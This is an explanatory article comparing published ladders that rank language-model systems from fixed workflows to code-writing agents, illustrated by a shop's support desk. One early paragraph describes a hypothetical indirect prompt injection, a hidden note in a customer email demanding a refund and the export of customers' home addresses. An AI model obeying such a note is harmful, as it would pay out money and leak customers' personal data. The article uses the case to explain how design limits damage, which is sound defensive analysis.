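# Developer ladders that rank AI systems from fixed workflows to self-directed agents

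## What do these ladders rank?

A developer ladder is a published list of designs for software that uses a language model, ordered by how much of the program's course the model decides. Companies that make tools for building such software have published several since 2023. Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting AI models, includes one in *What are agents?*, part of the documentation for its smolagents software library. That ladder starts with a program in which the model's answer doesn't affect what happens next and ends with one in which the model acts by writing code. Other ladders have different levels and names, but they all rank designs by how much of the control flow the model decides. Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, including where it branches, repeats and stops.

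### How a model's text becomes an action

A language model takes in text and produces text. Some models also accept images, as Hugging Face's beginner lesson *What is an Agent?* points out, but their output is still text. Each time a program sends text to a model and collects the answer, it makes one language-model call. The text it sends, called the prompt, usually contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and anything else the program adds. The answer has no effect until a program does something with it, such as show it on a screen, store it or treat it as a request to run other software. If the answer reads "I have refunded your order", no money moves unless a program issues the refund.

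Software that a model can request in this way is a tool. According to Hugging Face's *What are Tools?*, a tool consists of a written description, the code that does the work, and a statement of the inputs the code takes. The developer puts the description into the prompt. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, a model whose prompt describes a weather tool can answer with a line of text that names the tool and gives "Paris" as the input. The surrounding program recognises the line as a request, runs the weather code, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then writes a normal reply. The user usually sees only that reply, so it looks as if the model checked the weather itself.

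Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies the available operations and the format of their inputs, and the model determines when to request them. Claude receives a tool's description and results, but never its code. Each response includes a label giving the reason the model stopped writing. As long as the label indicates a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and sends it all back to the model. Any other label ends the cycle, whether the model completed its answer, hit a length limit or refused. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence, with the application executing the code.

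Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers. One request from a developer's program may set off several searches before an answer returns, up to a limit on the number of rounds. A program still turns the model's text into action, but the developer did not write it and does not take part while it runs.

In an ordinary program, tests chosen by the developer determine which steps run. A branch uses a test to select one of several paths, so a program might handle orders older than thirty days differently from other orders. A loop repeats steps until a test ends it. A language model's answer can replace either kind of test without changing the program's structure. Hugging Face writes the two cases as one-line patterns, an "if" whose condition is a model's decision and a "while" that repeats as long as the model decides to continue. The developer still writes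 the "if" and both of its paths, but the model's answer determines which path runs. A ladder ranks systems by how many such choices the developer has handed to the model, and which ones.

A developer can write all of this by hand, and Hugging Face recommends doing so for the simplest designs because the developer then understands and controls the system better. Longer cycles also need code to extract the tool request from the model's text, record earlier rounds so that the next prompt can include them, and log errors and try again when the model makes a mistake. An agent framework is a software library that supplies this code ready-made.

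### The support desk

The running example is a support desk that answers customers' emails for an online shop. One customer wants to know where a parcel is, another has received a broken kettle and wants a refund, and a third describes a problem that fits none of the shop's categories. The system's task is to read each email and deal with it, and it has six tools.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out or changes |
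|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | An order number or a customer's name | The items, the price and the delivery status |
| Read the refund policy | Nothing, or a topic | The shop's rules on returns |
| Search past tickets | Search words | Records of earlier exchanges with customers |
| Draft a reply | The points to cover | A text that stays inside the desk |
| Send an email | An address and a text | A message leaves the shop |
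| Issue a refund | An order number and an amount | Money leaves the shop |

The first three tools only fetch information, and a bad draft harms nobody until it is sent. Sending an email and issuing a refund change something outside the desk, and both are hard to undo. Anthropic classes email as an action with side effects, which a model can describe but only a tool can perform. The table doesn't show who decides which tool runs, or when. The same six tools could be used in a program where the developer set every step in advance, or in one where the model picks each step as it goes.

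The emails are untrusted text, meaning that someone other than the system's user or developer may have written them. Suppose one asks about a late parcel, then continues in white text on a white background with a note to the support assistant. The note says the manager has approved a full refund on this order and tells the assistant to issue it now, then search past tickets for home addresses and send them to an address given below. The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email together as text, and it may follow the note as if the shop had written it, which is called prompt injection. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes the indirect form of the attack, in which an application carries out hostile instructions contained in third-party content, and credits Greshake and colleagues with characterising it. Like any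 other text, the note moves no money until the model turns it into a tool request and the program runs the tool. The damage it can do therefore depends on which tools the model's answer can set off.

### Older scales of automation

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. Liu and colleagues trace the practice to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea machines in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). This report from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory reviewed remotely directed vehicles that search the seabed, recover objects and handle equipment. Much of it concerned the relative roles of the human and the computer, and what Sheridan and Verplank called supervisory control, in which a person oversees a partly autonomous machine. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the scale into a model with several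 types of automation as well as levels.

The best-known descendant is the scale for cars from SAE International, an engineering body. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which revises a document first issued in 2014, has six levels, from no driving automation at Level 0 through driver assistance, partial, conditional and high automation to full automation at Level 5. The definitions depend on what the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle each do in the driving. They also cover who takes over when the automation can't continue.

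SAE International assigns a level to whichever feature is active, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. The level depends on the role the driver is meant to have under the feature's design. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Developer ladders also classify systems by design, so a high level is not evidence that a system does its job well.

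Developer ladders rank how decisions are divided between code that a developer wrote beforehand and a model that produces its answers while the program runs, whereas the older scales rank how work is divided between a person and a machine. In *What is an AI agent?*, written for LangChain, a company that makes agent frameworks, Ou (2026) splits the division between code and model into three questions: who decides the output of each step, which step comes next, and what steps are available. At the lowest level of Ou's chart, hand-written code makes all three decisions, and they shift to the model as the levels rise. None of the questions concerns the person who uses or oversees the system.

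A system can rank high on one kind of scale and low on the other. A payroll program that pays ten thousand salaries overnight, with nobody at the screen, has taken over nearly all of the work from people. But it contains no language model, so it belongs on the lowest level of Ou's chart, which is for hand-written logic. The Hugging Face ladder has no level for it, because that ladder starts with a program that calls a model. A programming assistant that chooses every next step itself but waits for its user's consent before each command would rank high on a developer ladder and much lower on a scale of the older kind.

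This difference is easy to miss because developers took their vocabulary from the older tradition. LangChain, for example, refers to "levels of autonomy" and compares them with the levels for cars. The older kind of scale is also applied to AI agents. Liu and colleagues adopt five levels from Feng and colleagues, named for the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor. A phrase such as "Level 3 agent" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of scale the speaker means.

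### Why developers wanted a ladder

In 2023 and 2024, people used the word "agent" for software ranging from a single model with a few tools to programs such as AutoGPT, a 2023 open-source project that gave a model a goal and let it work on its own in a loop. Sequoia Capital's *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*, an investor's write-up of an interview with LangChain's founder Harrison Chase, described AutoGPT in hindsight as too general and unconstrained.

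In LangChain's *What is an agent?*, published in June 2024, Chase defined an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application. He conceded that a program in which a model merely picks between two paths meets this definition, although few people would call it an agent. He therefore adopted a suggestion from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of machine learning, that developers stop arguing over which systems are true agents and accept that systems can be agentic to different degrees. Chase had shown a slide of such degrees in a talk the year before.

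He also had a practical reason for grading systems. The more the model decides, he argued, the harder it is to predict which steps a run will take. Developers then need to be able to inspect a run and correct it midway, test the intermediate steps as well as the final result, and repeat each test, because randomness accumulates from one step to the next. LangChain sells software for these jobs, so the argument suits its business. Most of it is still sound, because a program that takes different steps from run to run is harder to test than one that always takes the same steps.

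The programmer Simon Willison had a different complaint, writing in *Building effective agents* in December 2024 that most people who used the word "agent" seemed to assume that everyone else shared their definition. He was commenting on an Anthropic article, which he praised for defining its terms at the start. In that article, workflows follow patterns that a developer defined beforehand, while in agents the model directs the process. Stating these definitions let readers understand what the article was about even if they disagreed with the division.

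The ladders have not settled what "agent" means. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) still find no standard definition, and they note that computer scientists have used the term in disparate ways since the 1970s. They see this as a problem for research, because evaluations that all claim to test "agents" may test quite different abilities. The ambiguity also affects users. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to send a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go in acting on it.

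The company definitions of "agent" that Lassiter and Bent compare differ even in what they describe. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on the user's behalf. Like the older scales, this definition describes the person and the machine. Anthropic's describes the model and the code, because it depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. Carmakers have a single numbered scale, but the AI industry has not agreed on one, as Ou acknowledged in July 2026.

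## What changes at each level, from simple processor to code-writing agent?

For any program that contains a language model, the Hugging Face ladder defines the model's level of agency as its influence on the course of the program. (The documentation's definition has "input" where it presumably means "output", because every level concerns what the program does with the model's answer.) Agency in this sense depends on the program around the model, so the same model can have none in one program and a great deal in another, and a developer can change the amount by rewriting a few lines of code.

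Hugging Face defines agency as a continuous spectrum, with no point at which a program becomes an agent, but it doesn't offer a way to measure the model's influence on the program. Its ladder is a table of six designs, each with a line of sample code and a rating from zero to three stars. The sample code is more informative than the stars because it shows which decision the developer has handed to the model.

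### Simple processor, router and tool call

The pattern for a simple processor is `process_llm_output(llm_response)`. The program calls the model and then handles the answer the same way, whatever it contains. At the support desk, ordinary code would find the order number in the email, look up the order, and put the email and the delivery status into a prompt. The model would write a reply, and the program would save it as a draft for an employee to check.

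The model controls only the wording. If the email contained the hidden note about a refund, the draft might promise one, but the program has no code to issue it. The wording can still matter a good deal, because if the developer removed the employee and had the program send every draft, customers would receive whatever the model wrote. The design would still have no stars, because the program would send each draft regardless of its content.

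A router is a branch in which the model's answer determines the path the program takes: `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()`. The desk needs three paths, for parcels, refunds and everything else, so the program asks the model to answer with one of three words and runs the matching path. The developer also has to handle answers that match none of the three words, for instance by sending the email to an employee.

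On the refund path, ordinary code looks up the order, compares the delivery date with the shop's time limit and refunds the recorded price. The hidden note could make the model classify a parcel query as a refund request, but it could not raise the amount or get a refund for an order past the time limit.

In a tool call, `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)`, the model chooses both the function and its arguments, or inputs. A router can only select something the developer wrote out in full, but the developer can't list every possible tool call in advance. For example, the model might look up order 4471 or issue a £35 refund on it. The router's refund path took the amount from the shop's records, but in a tool call the model supplies it, so any check on the amount has to be inside the refund tool or in code that runs just before it.

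After the tool runs, the program follows fixed steps, perhaps including a second model call that turns the result into a draft. The model chooses a tool only once, so it can't look up the order and then use what it finds to decide about the refund.

### The multi-step loop

The multi-step agent removes that restriction. Its pattern, `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()`, lets the model decide whether to take another step and when the task is finished. Hugging Face also gives a longer version, with five lines of simplified code that carry out the agent loop:

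1. `memory = [user_defined_task]` creates a list and puts the task in it. At the desk, the task is the customer's email with an instruction to deal with it.
2. `while llm_should_continue(memory):` starts another round if the model, given everything in the list so far, decides to go on.
3. `action = llm_get_next_action(memory)` gets the next action from the model, such as a request to look up an order.
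4. `observations = execute_action(action)` runs the requested tool and keeps the result. This is the line at which money can move or an email can leave the shop.
5. `memory += [action, observations]` adds the action and its result to the list, and the program goes back to the second line.

According to Hugging Face's *How do multi-step agents work?*, the memory in the smolagents library is a log that the library turns into chat messages before each call to the model. The library can also run functions the developer has attached to the end of each step. The page traces the design to ReAct (from "reason" and "act"), a method from Yao and colleagues (2022). At each step, the model writes some reasoning about the task and then an action.

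For the customer with the broken kettle, one run might go as follows.

| Round | Action the model chooses | Result added to memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 4471 | Kettle, £35, delivered six days ago |
| 2 | Read the refund policy on damaged goods | Full refund within 30 days of delivery |
| 3 | Issue a refund of £35 on order 4471 | Refund confirmed |
| 4 | Draft a reply with an apology and the amount | Text of the reply |
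| 5 | Send the reply to the customer | Email sent |
| 6 | Give the final answer: refund paid, customer informed | None; the loop ends |

The model, rather than the developer, chose this sequence. The loop doesn't require it to read the policy before it pays, and on another run it might pay first or search past tickets as well. This freedom also lets the agent recover from problems. If the customer had mistyped the order number, the first round would return an error, the error would go into memory, and the model could try the customer's name instead. A fixed workflow can do this only if its developer foresaw the mistake.

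The real library ends a run a little differently from the five lines. Hugging Face's *Agents*, a guided tour of smolagents, includes the log of an agent that had to find the most downloaded text-to-video model on the company's site. In the first step, the model called a developer-supplied search tool, and the program printed the result. In the second, it called a function named `final_answer` with that result, which ended the run. The program therefore keeps starting new rounds until the model submits a final answer, without separately asking it whether to continue. Because each round resends the record, the count of input tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, rose from 2,069 after the first step to 4,288 after the second.

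Developers keep some control over when the loop ends. The library's reference page for version 1.26.0, also titled *Agents*, lists a default maximum of 20 steps, which the developer can change. The developer can also supply functions that test a final answer before the program accepts it. A program can interrupt a running agent, but according to the guided tour, the agent finishes its current step before stopping. An employee who pressed a stop button during round 3 would prevent the email but not the refund. The model controls how long the run continues up to the maximum number of steps, which doesn't restrict what the model does in those steps.

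### Agents that start other agents or write code

In a multi-agent system the pattern is `if llm_trigger(): execute_agent()`. The model decides whether and when to start another agent, which then runs its own loop with its own tools and memory. The support desk could have a manager agent that reads each email, a refund agent that can look up orders, read the policy and pay refunds, and a correspondence agent that searches past tickets and writes to customers. For the broken kettle, the manager might start the refund agent with the task of settling order 4471, wait for its report, and pass the outcome to the correspondence agent. The developer decides which agents exist and which tools each one has, while the model writes the tasks they receive.

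To set this up in smolagents, a developer gives the second agent a name and a description. The library puts both in the manager's prompt, as it does for tools, and the manager calls the agent much as it would call a tool. The guided tour recommends separate agents because each can specialise and the web pages one agent reads don't fill up another's memory. The manager works from the other agent's report, plus a summary of the run if the developer chooses to add one, so it may have less information than if it had done the job itself.

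A code agent acts by writing a program. The pattern in the table, `def custom_tool(args): ...`, starts a function definition in the programming language Python and represents a model writing a tool the developer never supplied. A conventional tool-calling agent writes each action in JSON, a text format for labelled values, giving the tool's name and inputs. An action in code can also contain loops and conditions, and can pass one function's result directly to another, according to Hugging Face's *smolagents*.

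Suppose a batch of kettles was faulty, and an employee asks the desk to refund the forty customers who bought one. An agent that requests one tool per round needs forty rounds to look up the orders and forty more to refund them, well over the default maximum number of rounds. A code agent can write a short function that looks up an order and refunds its price, then run it on all forty orders in a single round.

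At the other levels the developer writes every "if" and "while", but a code agent writes some of them itself. In terms of Ou's three questions, it is also the first design on this ladder in which the model can add to the available steps. The developer still decides which tools and outside libraries the code may use, and can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. But a step limit restrains a code agent less than it restrains an agent that requests one tool at a time, because the code can issue forty refunds in a single step. If an interruption takes effect only at the end of that step, all forty will already have been issued.

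Code agents are also the library's default. Hugging Face prefers them and keeps the JSON version for narrower cases where one tool call per step is enough. Its example is web browsing, where the agent must see how each action changed the page before choosing the next.

### When Hugging Face advises against agents

Hugging Face's documentation warns that agents are "often overkill" and does not tell developers to aim for the top of the ladder. Its example is a website that sells surfing trips. If the company knows that every visitor wants either to learn about trips or to talk to the sales team, it can let visitors choose, then give the first group a search bar and the second a contact form. A developer can write all of this in ordinary code, without a language model.

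Such a system avoids errors introduced by a model, but Hugging Face overstates its reliability by calling it "100% reliable", because ordinary code has faults too. For simplicity and robustness, the documentation recommends leaning towards no agentic behaviour. This advice dates from the library's launch. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Smolagents is a Simple Library to Build LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) attributes the same words to the Hugging Face engineers Aymeric Roucher, Merve Noyan and Thomas Wolf.

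A harder request comes from a customer who could come on Monday but has forgotten their passport and may be delayed until Wednesday. They want to know whether they and their belongings can go surfing on Tuesday morning, with cancellation insurance. Neither the search bar nor the contact form can handle this. Hugging Face suggests a multi-step agent that can check the weather forecast, travel distances, staff availability and the company's own information. A loop suits the request because the result of one search can determine whether the next is needed. For example, if no instructor is free on Tuesday, the agent doesn't need to check the forecast.

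According to the documentation, a developer needs more flexibility when the fixed workflow "falls short too often", but it gives no threshold. Its surfing company example also skips the levels in between. The company could keep its two fixed paths and add a router that sends unusual requests to a person or an agent. At the support desk, fixed paths would handle the late parcel and the broken kettle, and only the third customer, whose problem fits none of the shop's categories, would need anything more flexible.

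According to the same page, most real-life tasks do not fit fixed workflows, and its example is the surfing request. If that were true, the advice to avoid agents would rarely apply. One invented request can't show how common such cases are, and a developer would learn more from a sample of the shop's actual emails.

### How the stars changed

Hugging Face has rated the same design differently over time. It announced smolagents on 31 December 2024, according to noze's *SmolAgents*. *Agents, agents, better agents…*, a blog post by software engineering professor Staron, reproduces the table from that announcement. That table had five levels, gave the multi-step agent three stars, and had no entry for code agents. By November 2025 the documentation had the six-level table.

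| Level | Stars at launch, December 2024 | Stars in the documentation by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | 0 | 0 |
| Router | 1 | 1 |
| Tool call | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-step agent | 3 | 2 |
| Multi-agent | 3 | 3 |
| Code agent | Not listed | 3 |

Hugging Face probably revised the table in stages. The version in Analytics Vidhya's *SmolAgents by Hugging Face* already describes the router as an "if/else switch", as the documentation now does, but still gives the multi-step agent three stars. Hugging Face's beginner course still had the launch ratings in April 2026. It credits its table to the smolagents guide, which by then rated the multi-step agent one star lower.

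The multi-step agent lost a star although its code pattern, and so the model's influence on the program, stayed the same. Hugging Face doesn't explain the change in the documentation. It probably wanted to rank code agents above multi-step agents and had only three stars to work with. If so, the stars rank each design against the others in the table, and adding a design can change the other ratings. "A three-star agent" could mean an ordinary multi-step loop in the course but not in the current documentation.

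The current ranking also ties the multi-step agent with the tool call, although the agent makes the same kind of choice repeatedly and also decides when to stop. With the desk's six tools, a single call allows six choices, ignoring the inputs. Three rounds allow 216 sequences, and ten rounds allow about 60 million. A sensible model would never choose most of these, but the developer cannot review them one by one the way they can review a router's branches. By Hugging Face's own definition of agency, the multi-step agent should rank above the tool call, as it did at launch.

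The tie between multi-agent systems and code agents is easier to defend. Multi-agent systems let the model start further runs and code agents let it write new steps, so neither clearly gives the model more influence. *llm control levels*, a page from another online course, avoids ties by giving each design its own number. Choosing functions is Level 2, controlling the flow is Level 3, starting other workflows is Level 4 and writing code is Level 5. This puts tool calls and loops on separate levels, but it also ranks every code agent above every multi-agent system, even though a code agent limited to one step may well decide less than a manager whose agents can each take twenty.

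Combined designs are even harder to rate. Suppose the support desk uses a router for all its emails, and the router starts a multi-step agent for the difficult ones. The router alone has one star and the multi-step agent has two. But because a model's decision starts an agent, the combined design also matches the multi-agent pattern, which has three. The table has no rule for choosing among these ratings, and most emails would never reach the agent.

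## Do the ladders agree on where a system belongs?

The published ladders put an agent that makes its own tools at the top, but they disagree about most simpler designs. LangChain's ladder helps explain why, because its three questions apply to any system: who decides what each step outputs, which step comes next, and which steps are available.

### LangChain's six levels

*What is a "cognitive architecture"?* by LangChain's founder, Chase (2024), gives the fullest definitions of the levels. Chase defines a cognitive architecture as the flow of code, prompts and model calls that turns a user's input into an action or a reply. Applying the three questions to his definitions gives these answers.

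| Level | Output of a step | Next step | Available steps | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | Code | Code | A program finds the order number and sends a standard delivery notice |
| Single model call | Model | Code | Code | Code looks up the order and the model writes the reply |
| Chain | Model, at several steps | Code | Code | One call writes search words, code searches past tickets, a second call writes the reply |
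| Router | Model | Model, without repeats | Code | The model picks the parcel, refund or general path |
| State machine | Model | Model, with repeats | Code | The model looks things up and redrafts until it decides to stop, along paths the developer allowed |
| Autonomous agent | Model | Model | Model | The model writes a new tool and uses it on later emails |

The three questions alone sort the levels into only four groups, because a single call and a chain get the same answers, and so do a router and a state machine. Chase separates a chain from a single call by the number of calls, and a state machine from a router by the loop. The loop matters more to the developer. The developer knows every step of a chain in advance, but a router makes the path uncertain, and a state machine could in theory call the model an unlimited number of times. Chase adds that no level is strictly better than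 the others, because each suits different tasks.

Products sold as agents may sit lower on this ladder than the name suggests. In *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture*, Chase (2023) wrote that many of the useful "autonomous agents" he saw were chains or state machines. GPT-Researcher, which writes research reports, always generates sub-questions, collects links for each, summarises the pages and combines the summaries, so he called it a complex chain. Sweep, a programming tool, searches the code, makes a plan, carries it out and checks the result. If the check fails, it makes a new plan, so Chase called it a state machine. But if ordinary software tests perform that check, code determines whether the steps repeat. The answers to the three questions would then be the same for Sweep as for a chain, even though Sweep contains a loop.

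### How the top level changed

Chase's November 2023 post has five levels, from a single model call to agents. It leaves out plain code, which he had included in a six-row table at a conference that year. He wrote the post three weeks after OpenAI announced GPTs and the Assistants API. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users can customise with instructions, documents and functions, and the Assistants API is a similar product for developers. Both ran a plain tool loop, like Hugging Face's multi-step agent, and Chase put them at Level 5, the top. At Level 4, the state machine, the developer lists the permitted moves between steps, and OpenAI's products had no such list.

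LangChain's post of June 2024 places the same kind of loop one level lower, classing a system that runs until the model decides to finish as a state machine. Its example for the top level is Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft, writes code for new skills and saves it for later use. In July 2024, Chase defined an autonomous agent as a system that starts to decide which steps are available and what its instructions are, by changing its own prompts, tools or code. A customised ChatGPT with a fixed set of functions does not meet this definition.

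Chase doesn't explain the move, but the wording of the third question may account for it. *Building Context-Aware Reasoning Applications with LangChain and LangSmith* (Chase, 2023), the written version of the conference talk, has a table whose last column concerns the available *sequences* of steps. In a loop over six fixed tools, the model can use the tools in any order but can't add a seventh. The loop therefore reaches the top level if the question is about sequences, but not if it is about steps. In the talk, Chase allowed systems to reach the top level either way, with AutoGPT as the example of a loosely ordered loop and Voyager as the example of a growing set of tools. Chase also treated the whole classification as provisional.

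Even under the later definitions, a plain tool loop falls somewhere between a state machine and an autonomous agent. Chase's state machine limits both which actions the model can take and what runs after each one, whereas a plain tool loop has only the first limit.

LangChain's rewritten page of July 2026 keeps the six levels and the three questions, but it doesn't settle which level is the lowest that counts as an agent. Ou first writes that an agent starts when the model chooses the next step, which makes a router the simplest agent. Further down, Ou describes an agent as a model running in a loop, which excludes routers.

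### Google's five levels

Google's ladder appears in *Introduction to Agents*, a guide for developers by Blount, Gulli and colleagues (2025). The guide was the first day's reading in an online course, according to Sharma's *5 Must-Read AI Agent Research Papers by Google* (2025). Nawalgaria and Guan (2026) report in *Join the new AI Agents Vibe Coding Course from Google and Kaggle* that Google counted more than 1.5 million learners on that course. Many developers may therefore know this ladder better than LangChain's.

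Level 0 is a language model on its own, without tools or memory. It can explain the rules of baseball but can't give last night's score. At Level 1 the model can use tools, so it can search for the score. At Level 2 it plans multi-part tasks and selects the information each part needs. To find a good coffee shop halfway between two offices, it gets the midpoint from a map tool, then searches that town for shops rated at least four stars. Level 3 is a team of agents. To launch a pair of headphones, a manager agent assigns the price research, the press release and the web page to three specialist agents. At Level 4 the system detects that it lacks an ability and creates a tool or an agent to supply it.

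The same program, a loop with a search tool and a map tool, could handle both the baseball and coffee examples. The model would make one request for the score and two for the coffee shop. The three questions have the same answers for both runs, yet the first is an example of Level 1 and the second of Level 2. Google separates these levels by how well the model plans and how much planning the task needs. A developer might therefore raise a system from Level 1 to Level 2 by installing a better model, without changing who decides anything. A better model would not change the system's level on Hugging Face's ladder, because that level depends on the surrounding program.

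Google's Level 4 is closer to the top of LangChain's ladder, since the model adds to the available steps. In Google's example, the manager agent needs to track social media posts about the headphones but has no tool for it. It calls a tool, AgentCreator, which builds a new agent for the job. The developer had to supply AgentCreator, so the developer still decided that the model could create agents, but didn't decide which ones.

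Google's ladder has no level for a chain or a router, because Blount and colleagues distinguish an agent from a model in a "static workflow". The two may differ little in practice. In their support example, a customer asks where an order is, and the agent plans three steps: find the order, use its tracking number to query the carrier, and write the answer. The customer would have received the same reply if a developer had fixed those steps in advance, so only the program's design shows whether the model could have done something else.

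### Ng's case for degrees

Chase took from Andrew Ng the idea that systems can be agentic to different degrees. In *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong*, Ng (2024) wrote that a single prompt is clearly not an agent and that a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is one, with a grey zone in between.

His reasons for preferring degrees are more about people than software. Machine learning researchers count linear regression, a method from the early 1800s, as part of their field. But about twenty years before he wrote, he saw several statistics departments dismiss machine learning as not really statistics, and he believes this is one reason it grew up mainly in computer science. A broad term would also encourage newcomers to start with simple workflows and make them more sophisticated later.

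This is a good argument against excluding people, but it doesn't help a developer decide which of two systems in the grey zone is more agentic. The broad term also became less informative. It includes every degree of agency, so nobody has grounds to object when it is applied loosely. In 2024 Ng took "agentic" as a sign that a technically informed person had written an article, because marketers hadn't yet adopted the word. In a later conversation, Salesforce's *Andrew Ng on Building with AI*, he complains that marketers now put it on everything.

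Ng still prefers to speak of degrees of agency. In a conversation with Chase, summarised in getAbstract's *Andrew Ng* (2025), he adds that most business processes are simple, mostly linear and only partly agentic. If so, most business systems belong in the grey zone between workflows and agents, where the ladders are least consistent.

Systems can differ in how agentic they are without fitting on a single scale. Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted*, breaks "agenticness" into several characteristics, including interaction with an environment, goal-directed behaviour, learning, consistency over time and autonomy. One system might learn a great deal under close supervision, while another works alone and learns nothing. Ranking one above the other would require deciding whether learning or autonomy counts for more.

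### Why some systems have no ranking

LangChain's three questions have the same problem. One system ranks above another only if its model makes every decision that the other's model makes, plus at least one more. If each model makes a decision that the other doesn't, neither system ranks above the other. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order.

If each of the three questions is answered either "code" or "model", there are eight possible combinations of answers, which form 28 pairs. In 19 of those pairs, one combination gives the model every decision that the other does and at least one more, so it ranks higher. The remaining nine pairs can't be ranked because each combination gives the model a decision that the other leaves to code. LangChain's ladder follows one route through the eight combinations, giving the model first the output of a step, then the choice of the next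 step, then the choice of available steps. A developer could hand over the three decisions in six different orders, and a design that follows another order may have no clear place on the ladder.

Suppose the shop builds two versions of the desk to handle a batch of faulty kettles. In the first, the model works in a loop with the six fixed tools and sees each result before choosing the next action. In the second, the model writes a whole program once, and the program runs to the end without calling the model again.

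| Design | Output | Next step, chosen during the run | Available steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop over fixed tools | Model | Model | Developer |
| Program written once | Model | Code | Model |

The program can include a function that nobody supplied, such as one that compares the serial numbers on forty orders with a list of faulty kettles, while the loop's model can't add one. But if an order record shows that the customer has already received half the price back, the loop's model can read the policy before it pays. The program will still pay the full price, unless the model wrote code to handle that case.

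The model that writes the program decides the order of the steps before any result exists, while the model in the loop chooses each step after seeing the last result. Ranking the program higher because its model made all three decisions, including the order of the steps, would treat these as the same decision and hide the difference that matters to the customer with the half refund.

Developers do choose between designs like these. *Agentic AI Lecture Notes* (lifeodyssey, 2025), a learner's notes on a course by Ng, gives the example of finding the month with the highest hot chocolate sales. The notes recommend having the model write code for the whole calculation instead of making 24 separate tool calls. They class both designs as highly autonomous and don't rank one above the other.

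The problem also affects much simpler systems. LangChain's ladder puts a router that picks one of three standard replies two levels above a single model call that drafts the reply. The router chooses the program's path but writes nothing the customer reads, while the single call writes the whole reply but doesn't choose the path. The ranking is right only if choosing the path matters more than writing the reply.

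More questions would leave more pairs unranked. In his November 2023 post, Chase points out that either code or the model can decide what information goes into the prompt. The code could look up the order before every call, or the model could request it when needed. Adding this as a fourth question would give 16 sets and 120 pairs, 55 of them unranked.

### Five systems on the ladders

Five versions of the support desk show how the ladders differ in practice:

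- **Two-call chain:** one call writes search words, code searches past tickets, and a second call drafts a reply.
- **Router with refunds:** the model picks one of three paths, and the refund path pays the recorded price.
- **Read-only loop:** the model looks up orders, policies and past tickets as often as it likes, then reports to an employee.
- **Debate:** three models argue over an unusual claim, revise their arguments twice after reading each other's, and vote. They have no tools.
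- **Agent that saves tools:** the model works in a loop, writes new tools and keeps them for later emails.

None of the companies has rated these exact designs, so the placements below apply their published definitions.

| System | Chase, November 2023 | Chase, July 2024 | Hugging Face, current | Blount and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-call chain | Level 2, chain | Chain | Simple processor, no stars | Level 1 for its database search, but a workflow |
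| Router with refunds | Level 3, router | Router | Router, one star | Level 1 for its tool, but a workflow |
| Read-only loop | Level 5, agent | State machine | Multi-step agent, two stars | Level 1 or 2 |
| Debate | Level 2, chain | Chain | Simple processor, no stars | Level 0 for tools, Level 3 for teamwork |
| Agent that saves tools | Level 5, agent | Autonomous agent | Code agent, three stars | Level 4 |

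LangChain's ladder has a level for the two-call chain, but Hugging Face's does not. The model's search words change what the program finds, but the search and the second call run regardless, so the nearest Hugging Face level is the simple processor. Google's guide lists database retrieval among the abilities of a Level 1 agent, while Chase classes pipelines that retrieve documents between two model calls as chains. The two can agree if the model decides whether to search. Here, code always runs the search, so the system is a workflow and has no proper place on Google's ladder.

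LangChain and Hugging Face agree on where the router belongs because both rank systems by who picks the path. Its refund tool puts it above Google's Level 0, but its model doesn't work in the loop that Blount and colleagues require of an agent. The read-only loop ranks higher than the router on LangChain's and Hugging Face's ladders because its model chooses repeatedly and decides when to stop. But the router's model can decide whether a customer gets a refund, which the loop's model can't do. If the comparison includes what each decision is about as well as its kind, neither system ranks above the other.

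The ladders differ most on where to place the read-only loop. LangChain moved it down from the top level when its definition changed, and Hugging Face gives it the same two stars as a single tool call. On Google's ladder, its level depends on how much it plans. A query about one parcel may need a single lookup, while a disputed delivery may need several that build on one another, so the same program could be Level 1 for the first query and Level 2 for the second.

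Code runs the debate by calling each model three times in a fixed order, for nine calls in all. No model starts another or decides the program's path, so the debate is a chain on LangChain's ladder and a simple processor on Hugging Face's, even though it sounds like a multi-agent system. If the developer let one of the models decide when the argument was over, the debate would become a state machine at LangChain and a two-star system at Hugging Face, even though the models, and perhaps their arguments, would be the same. The debate is hard to place on Google's ladder because each level builds on the one before. The debaters work as a group, as at Level 3, but have none of the tools introduced at Level 1.

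Only the agent that saves tools reaches the top level on every ladder, though for different reasons. Hugging Face gives three stars to any agent that acts in code, even if its new functions disappear when the run ends. LangChain's example of its top level, Voyager, keeps the code it writes. On Google's ladder, the agent has the ability that defines Level 4, but it works alone and so lacks the teamwork that defines Level 3.

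## What separates a workflow from an agent?

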